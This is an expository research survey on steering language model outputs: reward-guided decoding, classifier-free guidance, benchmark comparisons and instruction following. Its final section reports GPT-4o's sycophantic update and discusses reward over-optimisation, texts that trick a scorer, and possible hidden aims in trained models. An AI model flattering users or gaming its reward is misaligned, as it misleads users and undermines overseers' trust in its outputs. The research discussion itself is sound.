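The classifier is reliable once the review is complete, so it still picks the right second word and every review comes out positive. But 83% of them are "very good", instead of the correct 33%. In a longer text, a badly chosen opening might leave no likely continuation that meets the goal.

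Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only to rank finished texts can give any score to unfinished ones. In their extreme case, it scores every unfinished text zero, so guidance changes only the last token. They propose also training the reward model on unfinished replies, treating the first part of a preferred reply as better than the first part of a rejected one. This gives sensible scores, but they show that it amounts to using a different tilted distribution for each length of text. The output therefore doesn't exactly match that of a model trained by reinforcement learning on complete replies.

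The last row of the table follows *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), which trains a reward model to score an unfinished text by its best completion. This works when searching for the highest reward, but it ignores how likely the base model is to generate that completion. Software that forces a model to follow a grammar has a similar problem, because it usually blocks only tokens that make a valid ending impossible. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a case with 17 valid strings that are equally likely under the base model. Each should appear 1/17 of the time, but blocking tokens one by one distorts these proportions.

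The correct factor also depends on the base model. If a different model followed "not" with "good" 80% of the time, the chance of success after "not" would be 0.2, and conditioning would favour "very". Yang and Klein trained their poetry classifiers on 10 million samples from GPT-2 medium, the model they were steering. They note that a user can replace the base model with any other that divides text into the same tokens. The classifier's estimates are then only approximate, because they still describe how GPT-2 would finish the text.

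### Classifier-free guidance

Dividing both sides of the formula by p(v|h) gives:

p(v|h, g) / p(v|h) = p(g|h, v) / p(g|h)

The left side compares a model's predictions with and without the goal. The right side is the classifier's estimate, divided by a number that is the same for every candidate token. A model that can make both predictions therefore has a built-in classifier. Ho and Salimans used this fact in 2022 to steer image generators, and called the method classifier-free guidance. It raises the ratio to a power γ, the guidance strength:

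q(v|h) ∝ p(v|h) × ( p(v|h, g) / p(v|h) )^γ

Setting γ = 0 gives the base model, and γ = 1 gives the conditioned model. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the goal. Some papers write the strength as γ − 1, so a strength of 1 in those papers corresponds to γ = 2 here.

The method combines goal conditioning with plug-and-play control. Developers train the model on goal signals but drop them at random, so that it also learns to predict without them. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) does this for a text diffusion model by sometimes replacing the whole condition with masks. During generation, the user can adjust γ without retraining the model, as in plug-and-play control. GeDi and DExperts also compare two predictions, but take them from separate small models.

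In the example with three continuations, the ratios of conditioned to base probability are about 0.47, 1.16 and 2.09. With a strength of 2, we square the ratios, multiply each by its base probability (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), and rescale the results so they sum to 1. This gives about 0.08, 0.29 and 0.63, the same as reward tilting with β = 0.5.

### Guiding tokens and guiding whole texts

That calculation treated each continuation as a single choice. When generating a text takes several choices, guiding each token gives a different result from guiding the text as a whole.

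In the two-word example, each finished review is either positive or not, so p(g|x) is 1 or 0, and squaring it changes nothing. Guiding whole reviews with a strength of 2 still gives "not bad" 67% of the time. Guiding token by token instead squares the chances of a positive review after each first word, from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.64 and 0.16. This raises the probability of "not" to 80%, and a strength of 3 would raise it to 89%.

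To match the whole-text target, guidance should weight an unfinished text by the average of p(g|x)^γ over its possible endings. Token-level guidance instead averages p(g|x) first and then raises the result to the power γ. The two weights are equal when γ is 1. When γ is above 1, token-level guidance undervalues openings whose endings vary widely in p(g|x) and favours those after which most endings succeed.

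Token-level guidance also has to rescale the probabilities at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far. Two derivations omit this rescaling and treat guiding each token as equivalent to applying the whole-text formula. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) does this for language models, and *Progress by Pieces* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does it for models that generate images token by token. The second paper does mention that the whole-output interpretation is generally wrong for diffusion models.

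Rescaling is easy for one token because the program only has to sum over the vocabulary. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that rescaling a full sequence requires additional techniques. One option is sequential Monte Carlo, which *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses to generate drafts from token-level products and then correct their weights towards the whole-text target.

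The correction may matter little for some tasks. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which combines a model's predictions from several lines of reasoning, found that a whole-answer correction mostly changed the wording of answers without affecting task performance. This evidence is indirect because the method multiplies several predictions together rather than raising a ratio to a power.

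Robot policies that refine noise into a movement have an equivalent problem. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the predictions of two policies at each refinement step, and shows that the mixture is exact at each noise level but only approximate for the final movement.

### CFGRL and the improvement theorem

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) connects guidance to reinforcement learning. Its method, CFGRL, trains one network to imitate recorded actions, given a label for how good each action is or which goal it led to. Training drops the label 10% of the time, and the user picks the guidance strength after training.

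Their theorem concerns any policy of the form:

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) × f(A(s, a))

Here π₀ is the recorded policy and A is the advantage. The function f must never be negative or fall as the advantage rises. Frans and colleagues prove that π then has an expected return at least as high as π₀'s. The average advantage under π₀ is zero in every situation, so moving probability towards actions with higher advantages makes the average zero or more. By a standard result, a policy that does at least as well in every situation also does at least as well overall.

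Raising f to any power γ ≥ 0 keeps both properties, so the theorem covers every guidance strength. However, it compares the guided policy only with the recorded one (γ = 0), so it doesn't prove that a strength of 3 is better than ordinary conditioning. It also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

The experiments address the comparison with ordinary conditioning. Simulated robots and other agents had to reach a goal in tasks such as mazes and moving blocks. A strength of 1 is goal-conditioned imitation, and the guided policy used a strength of 3 on every task. The table averages the success rates that Frans and colleagues report for each task:

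| Setting | Tasks | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and coordinates as input | 17 | 19.4% | 24.4% |
| Camera images as input | 7 | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| One policy sets subgoals, another acts | 17 | 27.9% | 40.6% |

The gains were uneven. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest maze for a simple moving point, but fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. Performance usually improved with strength, though on some tasks it declined beyond a certain point, which Frans and colleagues suggest happened because the policy had moved too far from its data.

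In another set of experiments, a learned value function labeled each action by whether its advantage was at least zero. CFGRL had or tied for the highest average score on 13 of 17 tasks, compared with methods such as advantage-weighted regression that used the same value function. In theory, guidance strength should have no effect here, because f is always 0 or 1 and raising it to a power changes nothing. Yet Frans and colleagues found that changing the strength could still improve the results. The theorem can't explain this improvement, which may come from imperfections in the trained network.

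Results with a large robot model were more modest. Park, Kim and colleagues (*ACG*, 2025) applied guidance to GR00T-N1, a vision-language-action model, by comparing its predictions with and without the written instruction. Average success rose from 38.8% to 42.5%. They note that this kind of guidance is often unstable because small changes in an instruction can lead to very different movements. Average success was higher, at 53.6%, when they instead compared the model with a version of itself that produced jerky, uncoordinated movements. RECAP relies mainly on the threshold for its advantage label rather than on a high guidance strength.

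### Guidance in language models

Language models can often use guidance without special training. Sanchez and colleagues treat the prompt as the condition g and get the second prediction by removing all or most of the prompt. Their method takes two passes through the model for each token.

Sanchez and colleagues tested a strength of 1.5 on nine benchmarks with three families of models. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. They describe the gains as consistent except on two benchmarks, but all four LLaMA models also got worse on two others, BoolQ and TriviaQA.

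Stronger guidance reduced variety. The smallest of three code-writing models solved 11.0% of programming problems on its first attempt without guidance, 11.8% with a guidance strength of 1.1 and 8.6% with a strength of 2. With 100 attempts per problem, even a strength of 1.1 lowered the share it solved from 22.0% to 20.1%. With guidance, the model never solved some hard problems that it had occasionally solved without it.

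The second prediction can also come from a different prompt. To make a chatbot follow an unusual instruction, such as to reply sadly, Sanchez and colleagues compared its predictions under the edited instructions with its predictions under the default ones. At a strength of 3, people judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed just as relevant to the question. Relevance began to fall at a strength of 4.

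As with DExperts, a high ratio between the two predictions can promote a token that is unlikely under both. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore excludes tokens to which the normally prompted model assigns very low probability. This departs from Bayes' rule but works well in practice.

Guidance is standard for image generators but not for language models. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, say that it doesn't reliably improve models that answer questions about images. They instead use guidance's comparison of two predictions during training. Their method runs the model on the original question and again with an added request for a wrong answer, then gives more weight in reinforcement learning to the tokens where the two predictions differ most. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the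 two probabilities reflects the model's own odds that the answer is correct. The method outperformed standard GRPO on tests of reasoning about images, even though the model wrote its answers without guidance.

### One target for training and decoding

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the reward-tilted distribution as its optimum:

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all texts. To see why q\* is the best, we can solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log( q\*(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z. Substituting it into the objective for any distribution q gives:

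Σ q(x) r(x) − β KL(q‖p) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q\*, so the objective reaches its maximum only at q\*.

Z is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can calculate it directly, but neither training nor decoding requires it. Reinforcement learning approximates q\* by changing the model's weights, while samplers such as the one by Dang and colleagues do so during decoding. If the reward is log p(g|x) and β = 1/γ, whole-text guidance with strength γ also targets q\*.

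The reward formula also shows that the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, from a fully trained model and its base model. It is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used training method, relies on this to learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. It also means that guidance can adjust the strength of training afterwards. For whole texts, squaring the ratio has the same effect as halving β.

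### Practical differences

The choice between the two routes therefore depends mostly on cost, access and how often the goals change:

| | Model trained on goals | Outside classifier or reward model | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The whole model, on labelled text | Usually a much smaller model, sometimes none | As for a conditioned model, or none if a prompt can state the goal |
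| Speed | Same as the base model | From slightly slower to hundreds of times slower | About half |
| Access needed | Weights, during training | Output probabilities, or internal activations for some methods | Output probabilities with and without the goal |
| Changing the strength | Only through the goals it has learned | At any time | At any time |
| New goal | New labels and training, unless the model generalises | New classifier, reward model or word list | New prompt or label the model understands |
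| Several goals at once | Training examples with several labels | Add the classifiers' log probabilities | One more pass per extra goal |

Training a goal into a model takes computation once, while controlling the model from outside adds computation to every token. Training therefore usually takes less computation overall when many users share the same few goals, and outside control takes less when only a few people need a goal. With guidance, the extra computation can partly replace a bigger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice their size, which take about as much computation. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks. The guided models did better on two of the others, and the unguided models did better on the remaining two. The guided models need less memory because they have half as many weights.

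Goals are easiest to combine when each has its own classifier. Yang and Klein added the log probabilities from their three poetry classifiers. They had to train the fine-tuned model in their comparison on all three conditions together, because there was no obvious way to combine separately trained models. Adding log probabilities assumes that the goals are independent, given the text so far. If a reply has a 50% chance of being short and a 50% chance of being thorough, the sum implies a 25% chance that it is both, but in reality few replies may be both.

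Classifier-free guidance can use a different strength for each goal. *Joint Language Modeling for In-the-Wild Speech-Scene Generation with Distinct Token Representations* (2026) generates speech with background sound, and guides the spoken words and the scene separately. This takes three passes per step, and users can adjust the two strengths to balance clear speech against a fitting background.

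A new goal can also be a new trade-off between properties that a model was already trained to condition on. In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) trained a small language model to write molecules from lists of chemical properties. When a user supplies a new reward function, their method samples property lists from real molecules and adds up the guidance for each list, weighted by how well its properties score under that function.

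They tested 24 reward functions on a scale where 0 is the unguided model and 1 is the reward for the ideal properties:

| Method | Average score | Work for each new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, 8 property lists | 0.44 | 8 extra predictions per token |
| Guidance, 64 property lists | 0.56 | 64 extra predictions per token |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 steps | 0.59 | A new training run |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | A longer training run |
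| Conditioning on the ideal properties | 0.73 | Working out what the ideal properties are |

Asking for the ideal properties did better than guidance on average, but worse than guidance or reinforcement learning on four rewards whose ideal properties rarely occur together in real molecules. On one of these it scored −0.14, below the unguided model, while guidance with 16 or more lists scored about 0.6. Peysakhovich and Berman also trained a model for 50 steps to match the guided predictions before using reinforcement learning, and it then reached high rewards in fewer steps. Longer training to match the predictions added little and eventually made the model break down.

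## Which methods control text best when they are measured alike?

Developers usually test their own control methods, each with different prompts and scoring methods. The published sentiment-control scores for GeDi and DisCup, for example, were obtained with different prompts and classifiers. A ten-point gap between two such scores may come from the tests rather than the methods. Lorandi and Belz removed these differences in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* by running 12 systems through the same tests.

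### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz began by searching the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, in September 2023. Out of 380 papers, 110 presented a new control method, and 44 of those dealt with the three most common goals: a positive or negative sentiment, a topic, or a list of words to include. Only 10 of the 44 had code and trained models that anyone could download. Lorandi and Belz dropped two of these because their topics didn't match the others. They then added two well-known systems from outside the archive and two chat models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 40B, which received the goal as a written instruction.

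Most systems continued 7,231 openings from four collections, with three random seeds and the settings from the original papers. Three classifiers judged the outputs for sentiment and topic, and each score is the average share that had the requested property:

| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% |
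| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

Prior CTG is a fine-tuned GPT-2 that learns vectors for each property and puts the requested ones in front of the text, so it belongs with the goal-conditioned models. GeDi steers a model from outside. The two performed almost equally well, while CTRL, which is also goal-conditioned, and DExperts, which also steers from outside, did badly. So whether a system relies on training or outside control doesn't determine how well it works.

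The topic scores are not fully comparable because the systems were not equally equipped for the four topics: world news, sports, business, and science and technology. PPLM had word lists only for science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system. CTRL had no code for world news, and its closest match for sports was "Fitness". All three classifiers had learned the topics from AG News, a collection of news stories, and GeDi and Prior CTG use its categories directly. Llama 2 received only the name of the topic, so it may have lost points for writing about business in a way that doesn't resemble a news story.

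DExperts scored almost exactly 50%, which is what a system that ignored the requested sentiment would get. Liu and colleagues had reported 95.4% on one of the same sets of prompts. A gap this large suggests that the requested sentiment never affected the output, perhaps because of a fault in the setup, so the low score is weak evidence against the method itself. Multi CTG, another of the 12 systems, also scored almost exactly at chance.

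Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores, from six systems, with the published ones. Five of the new scores were lower, including both of Prior CTG's (by about 8 points each) and the sentiment score of BOLT (65% instead of 80%). Three were higher, including the topic score of CAT-PAW, which adjusts the strength of steering from token to token (77% instead of 49%). The correlation between the published and new scores was only 0.31. With eight pairs, even a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance.

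### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Two of the three sentiment classifiers put GeDi ahead of Prior CTG, at 95% and 98%. The third put GeDi at 81% and Prior CTG at 92%. A study with only one classifier could therefore have reported either system as better. The third classifier comes from the paper that introduced Prior CTG, and it missed about a quarter of the reviews it should have picked out in a standard set. GeDi ranks third when the classifiers' scores are averaged but first when the classifiers vote.

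Fluency is harder to measure. Perplexity, the usual choice, penalises unusual words even in good sentences. In the sentiment test, PPLM's texts had an average perplexity of 30 and Falcon's had 1,911. Lorandi and Belz therefore also used the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which corrects for rare words:

SLOR(S) = ( log p(S) − log pᵤ(S) ) / |S|

SLOR is (ln p(S) − ln pᵤ(S)) / |S|, where p(S) is the probability that a language model gives to sentence S, pᵤ(S) is the product of its tokens' overall frequencies, and |S| is the number of tokens. Suppose ln p(S) and ln pᵤ(S) average −3 and −7 per token for a plain sentence, and −5 and −10 for one with rarer words. The plain sentence has a lower perplexity (about 20, compared with 148), but the other has a higher SLOR (5, compared with 4). Falcon and PPLM had nearly equal SLOR values, at 12.7 and 12.9.

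A high SLOR can also be misleading, because repetitive text is easy to predict. CTRL had the highest SLOR in the topic test, but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with between 59% and 89% for the other systems.

Averages cause a different problem when a user wants two properties at once. Papers often report the average of the two success rates, which hides how often a text has both:

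| System | Sentiment right | Topic right | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% |

The last column is close to the product of the first two. For Prior CTG, 0.855 × 0.649 is about 0.55. The systems therefore seem to meet or miss each goal almost independently, and success rates fall quickly as goals are added.

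In the keyword test, each request listed four words, such as "Bible", "church", "priest" and "saint". Llama 2 used at least one of them in 90% of its texts but all four in only 28%. BOLT used at least one in 99% and all four in 27%. C BART, which builds a sentence by inserting and replacing tokens around the keywords, included all four every time, but its sentences were short and had a much lower SLOR than Llama 2's.

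### Instructions against steering vectors

Activation steering was not among the 12 systems. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared it with written instructions and fine-tuning on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The study took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the feature descriptions of a sparse autoencoder and had a language model write training examples for each. The methods then had to work each concept into replies to 10 ordinary requests. The study used half of the requests to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to score the methods.

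The final score is the harmonic mean of a language model's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, each from 0 to 2. A reply rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. Averaging the two layers tested in each model gives:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
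| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the smaller model, an instruction did no better than the best fine-tuning method. It led on the larger model, where the steering vectors improved little or not at all. The difference vector was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, with an AUROC of 0.94, but it was poor at putting the concept into new text.

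Later papers have narrowed the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the autoencoder's score by selecting features for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to concepts using tags people had given to online posts, and came close to LoRA's score but not to that of instructions. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of zero to some replies that fully matched the requested concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that the training requests for some concepts were mathematics problems, while the test requests were general. This may handicap the methods that need training.

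*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports the strongest result for steering. It trains interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations. At one layer of each Gemma model, these interventions beat instructions because the replies expressed the concepts more strongly, though the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant.

The results also depend on the kind of goal. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on five simple constraints, such as writing in lowercase or ending with a fixed sentence. Instructions worked 90–96% of the time, while the best steering method worked 28–39% of the time. No steering method ever produced the fixed sentence. A steering vector can make some kinds of token more likely throughout a reply, but there is no obvious way to use it to specify an exact string at one position.

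Steering did slightly better than instructions when the models used tools over several turns, though both rarely succeeded. On Qwen3-8B, the best vector succeeded in 63 of 600 conversations and the instruction in 57. An instruction to reason more briefly cut the length of Llama's reasoning by 30% and lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 47.2%. The vector that shortened it most cut it by 23% and lowered accuracy to 33.8%.

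### How well do current models follow instructions?

An instruction is now usually enough to control a single broad property. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured 21 constraints separately and found almost perfect results for positive language, the constraint closest to the sentiment test above. Results varied more for rules about structure and formatting.

Problems appear when constraints accumulate. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time and checked every one with a program. The table shows how often the models met a constraint on its own and how often they met it across all prompts that included it:

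| Constraint | Alone | Across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write a set number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write a set number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |

Compliance drops most for constraints on structure because the model has to keep track of them throughout the reply. With k constraints, models met each one about 72% × 0.922^(k−1) of the time on average, which is 41% for eight. Only 5.7% of replies met all eight. If every model had the same 41% chance on every constraint, that figure would be below 0.1%, so a few strong models probably produced most of the replies that met all eight.

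The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint on 64% of prompts overall, but its rate fell below half when prompts had seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, as they seem to be in the older systems' results for sentiment and topic. If they are fully independent, a model must meet each constraint about 92% of the time to meet all of them on half of the prompts with eight constraints.

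Some of the failures come from the scoring. The models had to put their answers between tags, and when the tags were missing, the scoring program checked the whole response instead of just the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time, so its score may be too low.

That model came first on format constraints in *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test in which users add constraints over 4 to 10 turns of a conversation. It still met all of them in only 48.4% of tasks, and the average for 14 models was 25.1%. Nearly every task was one that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in at least one of eight attempts, so impossible requests can't explain these scores. Longer conversations had no detectable effect on success, but more constraints lowered it. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one.

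A second set of tasks covered goals that need judgement, such as tone and audience. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these. Switching the judging model changed scores by 5 to 9 points but barely affected the ranking. Neither Vasileva's test nor this one includes the newest models, which may do better. On IFEval, an older test with one to three constraints per prompt, leading models score close to 100%.

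### What is left for dedicated control methods?

One clear use for control beyond an instruction is enforcing exact requirements, since a program can check a word count or a list of keywords and reject replies that fail. When Vasileva let three models try each prompt five times and counted a prompt as a success if any reply was fully correct, the models could handle one or two more constraints. Asking them to plan first didn't help. Models can also be trained on such checks, but Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that a model rewarded for meeting simple checkable constraints may do so at the expense of the main task. Their benchmark therefore also scores the document the model has to write.

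Degree is another difficulty. "Fairly cheerful and slightly formal" doesn't tell a model how cheerful or how formal the text should be. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, let users set numerical targets for 17 properties, such as 0.9 for joy and 0.85 for humour. Their first step combines the predictions of several fine-tuned models, one for each property:

P(v) ∝ Q₁(v)^(w₁/W) × Q₂(v)^(w₂/W) × …

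Q₁ and Q₂ are the models' probabilities for token v, w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the user gives each property, and W is the sum of the weights. Only the ratio between the weights affects the first draft, so setting joy and humour both to 0.9 gives the same draft as setting both to 0.1. The level of each property therefore depends on the second step, in which classifiers measure how far the draft is from its targets and a language model writes ordinary instructions for revising it, which provide much of the control.

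Dedicated methods can also run on much cheaper hardware. In the comparison of 12 systems, Prior CTG needed 6.6 GB of memory and 0.35 seconds per text to control sentiment, while Llama 2 needed 138 GB and 1.9 seconds and scored slightly lower. PPLM needed only 1.5 GB but took 37 seconds. Small instruction-following models have improved since then, so this advantage has probably shrunk.

Resistance to interference is a stronger reason to build control into a model. Under Castillo and colleagues' attacks, prompted models lost most of the requested concept, while MANCELLE kept nearly all of it. Activation steering can also supplement an instruction. In *Steer Like the LLM*, models followed instructions more accurately with both than with the prompt alone, although some models' replies became less coherent.

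## Is conditioning on a goal safer than training to maximise a reward?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied with praise. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. According to Lambert's *Course on RLHF and post-training*, OpenAI's metrics had looked good for the training run, and the company later listed the reward signal among the things that went wrong.

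A score used in training only approximates what people want, so pushing it too high can make the real results worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Some argue that conditioning on a good score is less prone to it than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to raise a reward model's score.

### The case for conditioning

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks compares two ways to make a picture of a cat. One is to adjust an image until a classifier is as certain as possible that it shows a cat, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The other is to give an image generator the caption "cat", which produces a normal-looking cat because the generator samples from the kinds of picture it learned from. Marks similarly expects an agent that imitates people and is given a high target score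 to act like a person who does the task well.

Such a model can also pick up values that the score leaves out. If nobody in the recordings knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if breaking one doesn't lower the score. Because it learns from recordings, it doesn't have to try dangerous actions during training. Conditioning also preserves variety, since texts that meet the goal equally well keep their relative probabilities. This helps when a user wants several different drafts.

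How much protection conditioning on a goal gives depends on the type of target. A fixed target, such as 100 points, requires only a good enough result. A percentile target requires a result in, say, the top 5% of those seen so far, and a system that works this way is called a quantiliser. Marks prefers percentile targets to weighting actions by the exponential of their reward, because exponential weighting can make an action with a very high reward likely even if it was rare in the data.

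A percentile target limits how common any bad output can become. Conditioning on a goal makes an output at most 1/p(g) times as likely, where p(g) is the probability that the model meets the goal without conditioning. If 0.1% of a model's texts get high scores they don't deserve, asking for the top 5% can raise that share to at most 2%. Maximising reward has no such limit unless training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

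The limit is weaker when a model trains repeatedly on its own best results, as in Quark. Each round of selecting the top 10% can make a text ten times as likely, so three rounds can make it 1,000 times as likely. Marks suggests slowing this process by always taking about half of the training data from the original human attempts. He expects new tricks to spread gradually, which would give people time to notice them. But a model that has learned how its environment works might need only one successful example to change its strategy.

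Marks also points out that the method suits only tasks that people can demonstrate safely. It doesn't rule out that the model has developed hidden aims, and some harmful behaviour may differ only slightly from useful behaviour.

### How different are the two methods?

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty produces the reward-tilted base model. Marks explains how a score-conditioned model could produce the same distribution. Suppose a base model's texts score 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of the score and rescaling gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If a program draws a target score with these new probabilities and conditions the model on it, the texts follow the tilted distribution with β = 1. The safety of either method therefore depends partly on how far it moves from the base model.

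Researchers who defend RLHF add that conditioning also selects texts for their effects. The most useful texts tend to come from writers who plan and pursue goals, so a model that imitates the best-rated outputs will imitate such a writer, just as a model trained by reinforcement learning would. These researchers also think that ordinary fine-tuning on good examples causes many of the changes that critics blame on reinforcement learning. They concede that imitation has one advantage, because a model copying people won't deliberately do things those people wouldn't, while reinforcement learning may find creative and harmful ways to earn a reward.

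The two sides also disagree about what training reveals about a model. Supporters of conditioning argue that prediction training penalises any bias in the model's probabilities, so a conditioned model may portray a deceptive writer without being deceptive itself. Opponents reply that developers know what each method rewards, either accurate prediction or a high score, but don't know what the trained network is pursuing under either method.

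### How a rare score can select bad texts

An invented example shows why the size of the request matters. Out of every 1,000 texts from a base model, 999 have scores that match their true quality and follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining text uses a trick that fools the scorer. Trick texts score 8 on average, with the same spread, but their true quality is 2.

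| Score requested | How often the base model reaches it | KL divergence from the base model | Share of tricks | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Always | 0 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| Above 6 | 1 in 6 | 1.8 | 0.6% | 6.5 |
| Above 7 | 1 in 42 | 3.7 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| Above 8 | 1 in 540 | 6.3 | 27% | 6.6 |
| Above 9 | 1 in 5,300 | 8.6 | 83% | 3.2 |
| Above 10 | 1 in 43,000 | 10.7 | 99% | 2.1 |

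Asking for a score above 7 gives the best texts in the table. Asking for more than 9 gives worse texts than making no request, even though the model conditions perfectly in every row. Trick texts dominate at that level because honest texts rarely score above 9. If trick texts scored like honest texts, their share would stay at 0.1% whatever the request.

The third column follows from the KL divergence between the conditioned model and the base model, which is log(1/p(g)) when each text either meets the goal or doesn't. A rarer goal therefore moves the output further from the base model, much as a weaker KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.

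Users can also ask for a score higher than any in the training data, such as 2 when the training maximum was 1. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, which introduces software for training models such as GPT-2 on numerical scores, lists this option as a possible advantage. The safety argument is weakest for such requests, because the limit of 1/p(g) no longer applies.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

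In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models to imitate the gold model, then optimised texts for a proxy's score and checked how the gold score changed. They optimised with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n texts. Best-of-n is closely related to conditioning on the top 1/n of scores.

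For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the one in reward tilting):

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The score rises, peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n had gone further than reinforcement learning in both improving the texts and over-optimising them. But the relationship between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for both methods, so a given proxy score corresponded to roughly the same true quality whichever method had produced it.

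Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. This counts against the idea that a penalty alone makes reinforcement learning safe. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reviews the same results and notes that best-of-n often achieved a better balance between win rate and KL divergence than penalised reinforcement learning.

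Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train directly on human preferences, and the same formula fitted their results well. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

How far a developer can safely push a score depends on how much the scorer has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true improvement, using a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve:

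improvement ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model can't raise the limit. More data raises the limit only slowly. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data part of the limit by 37%.

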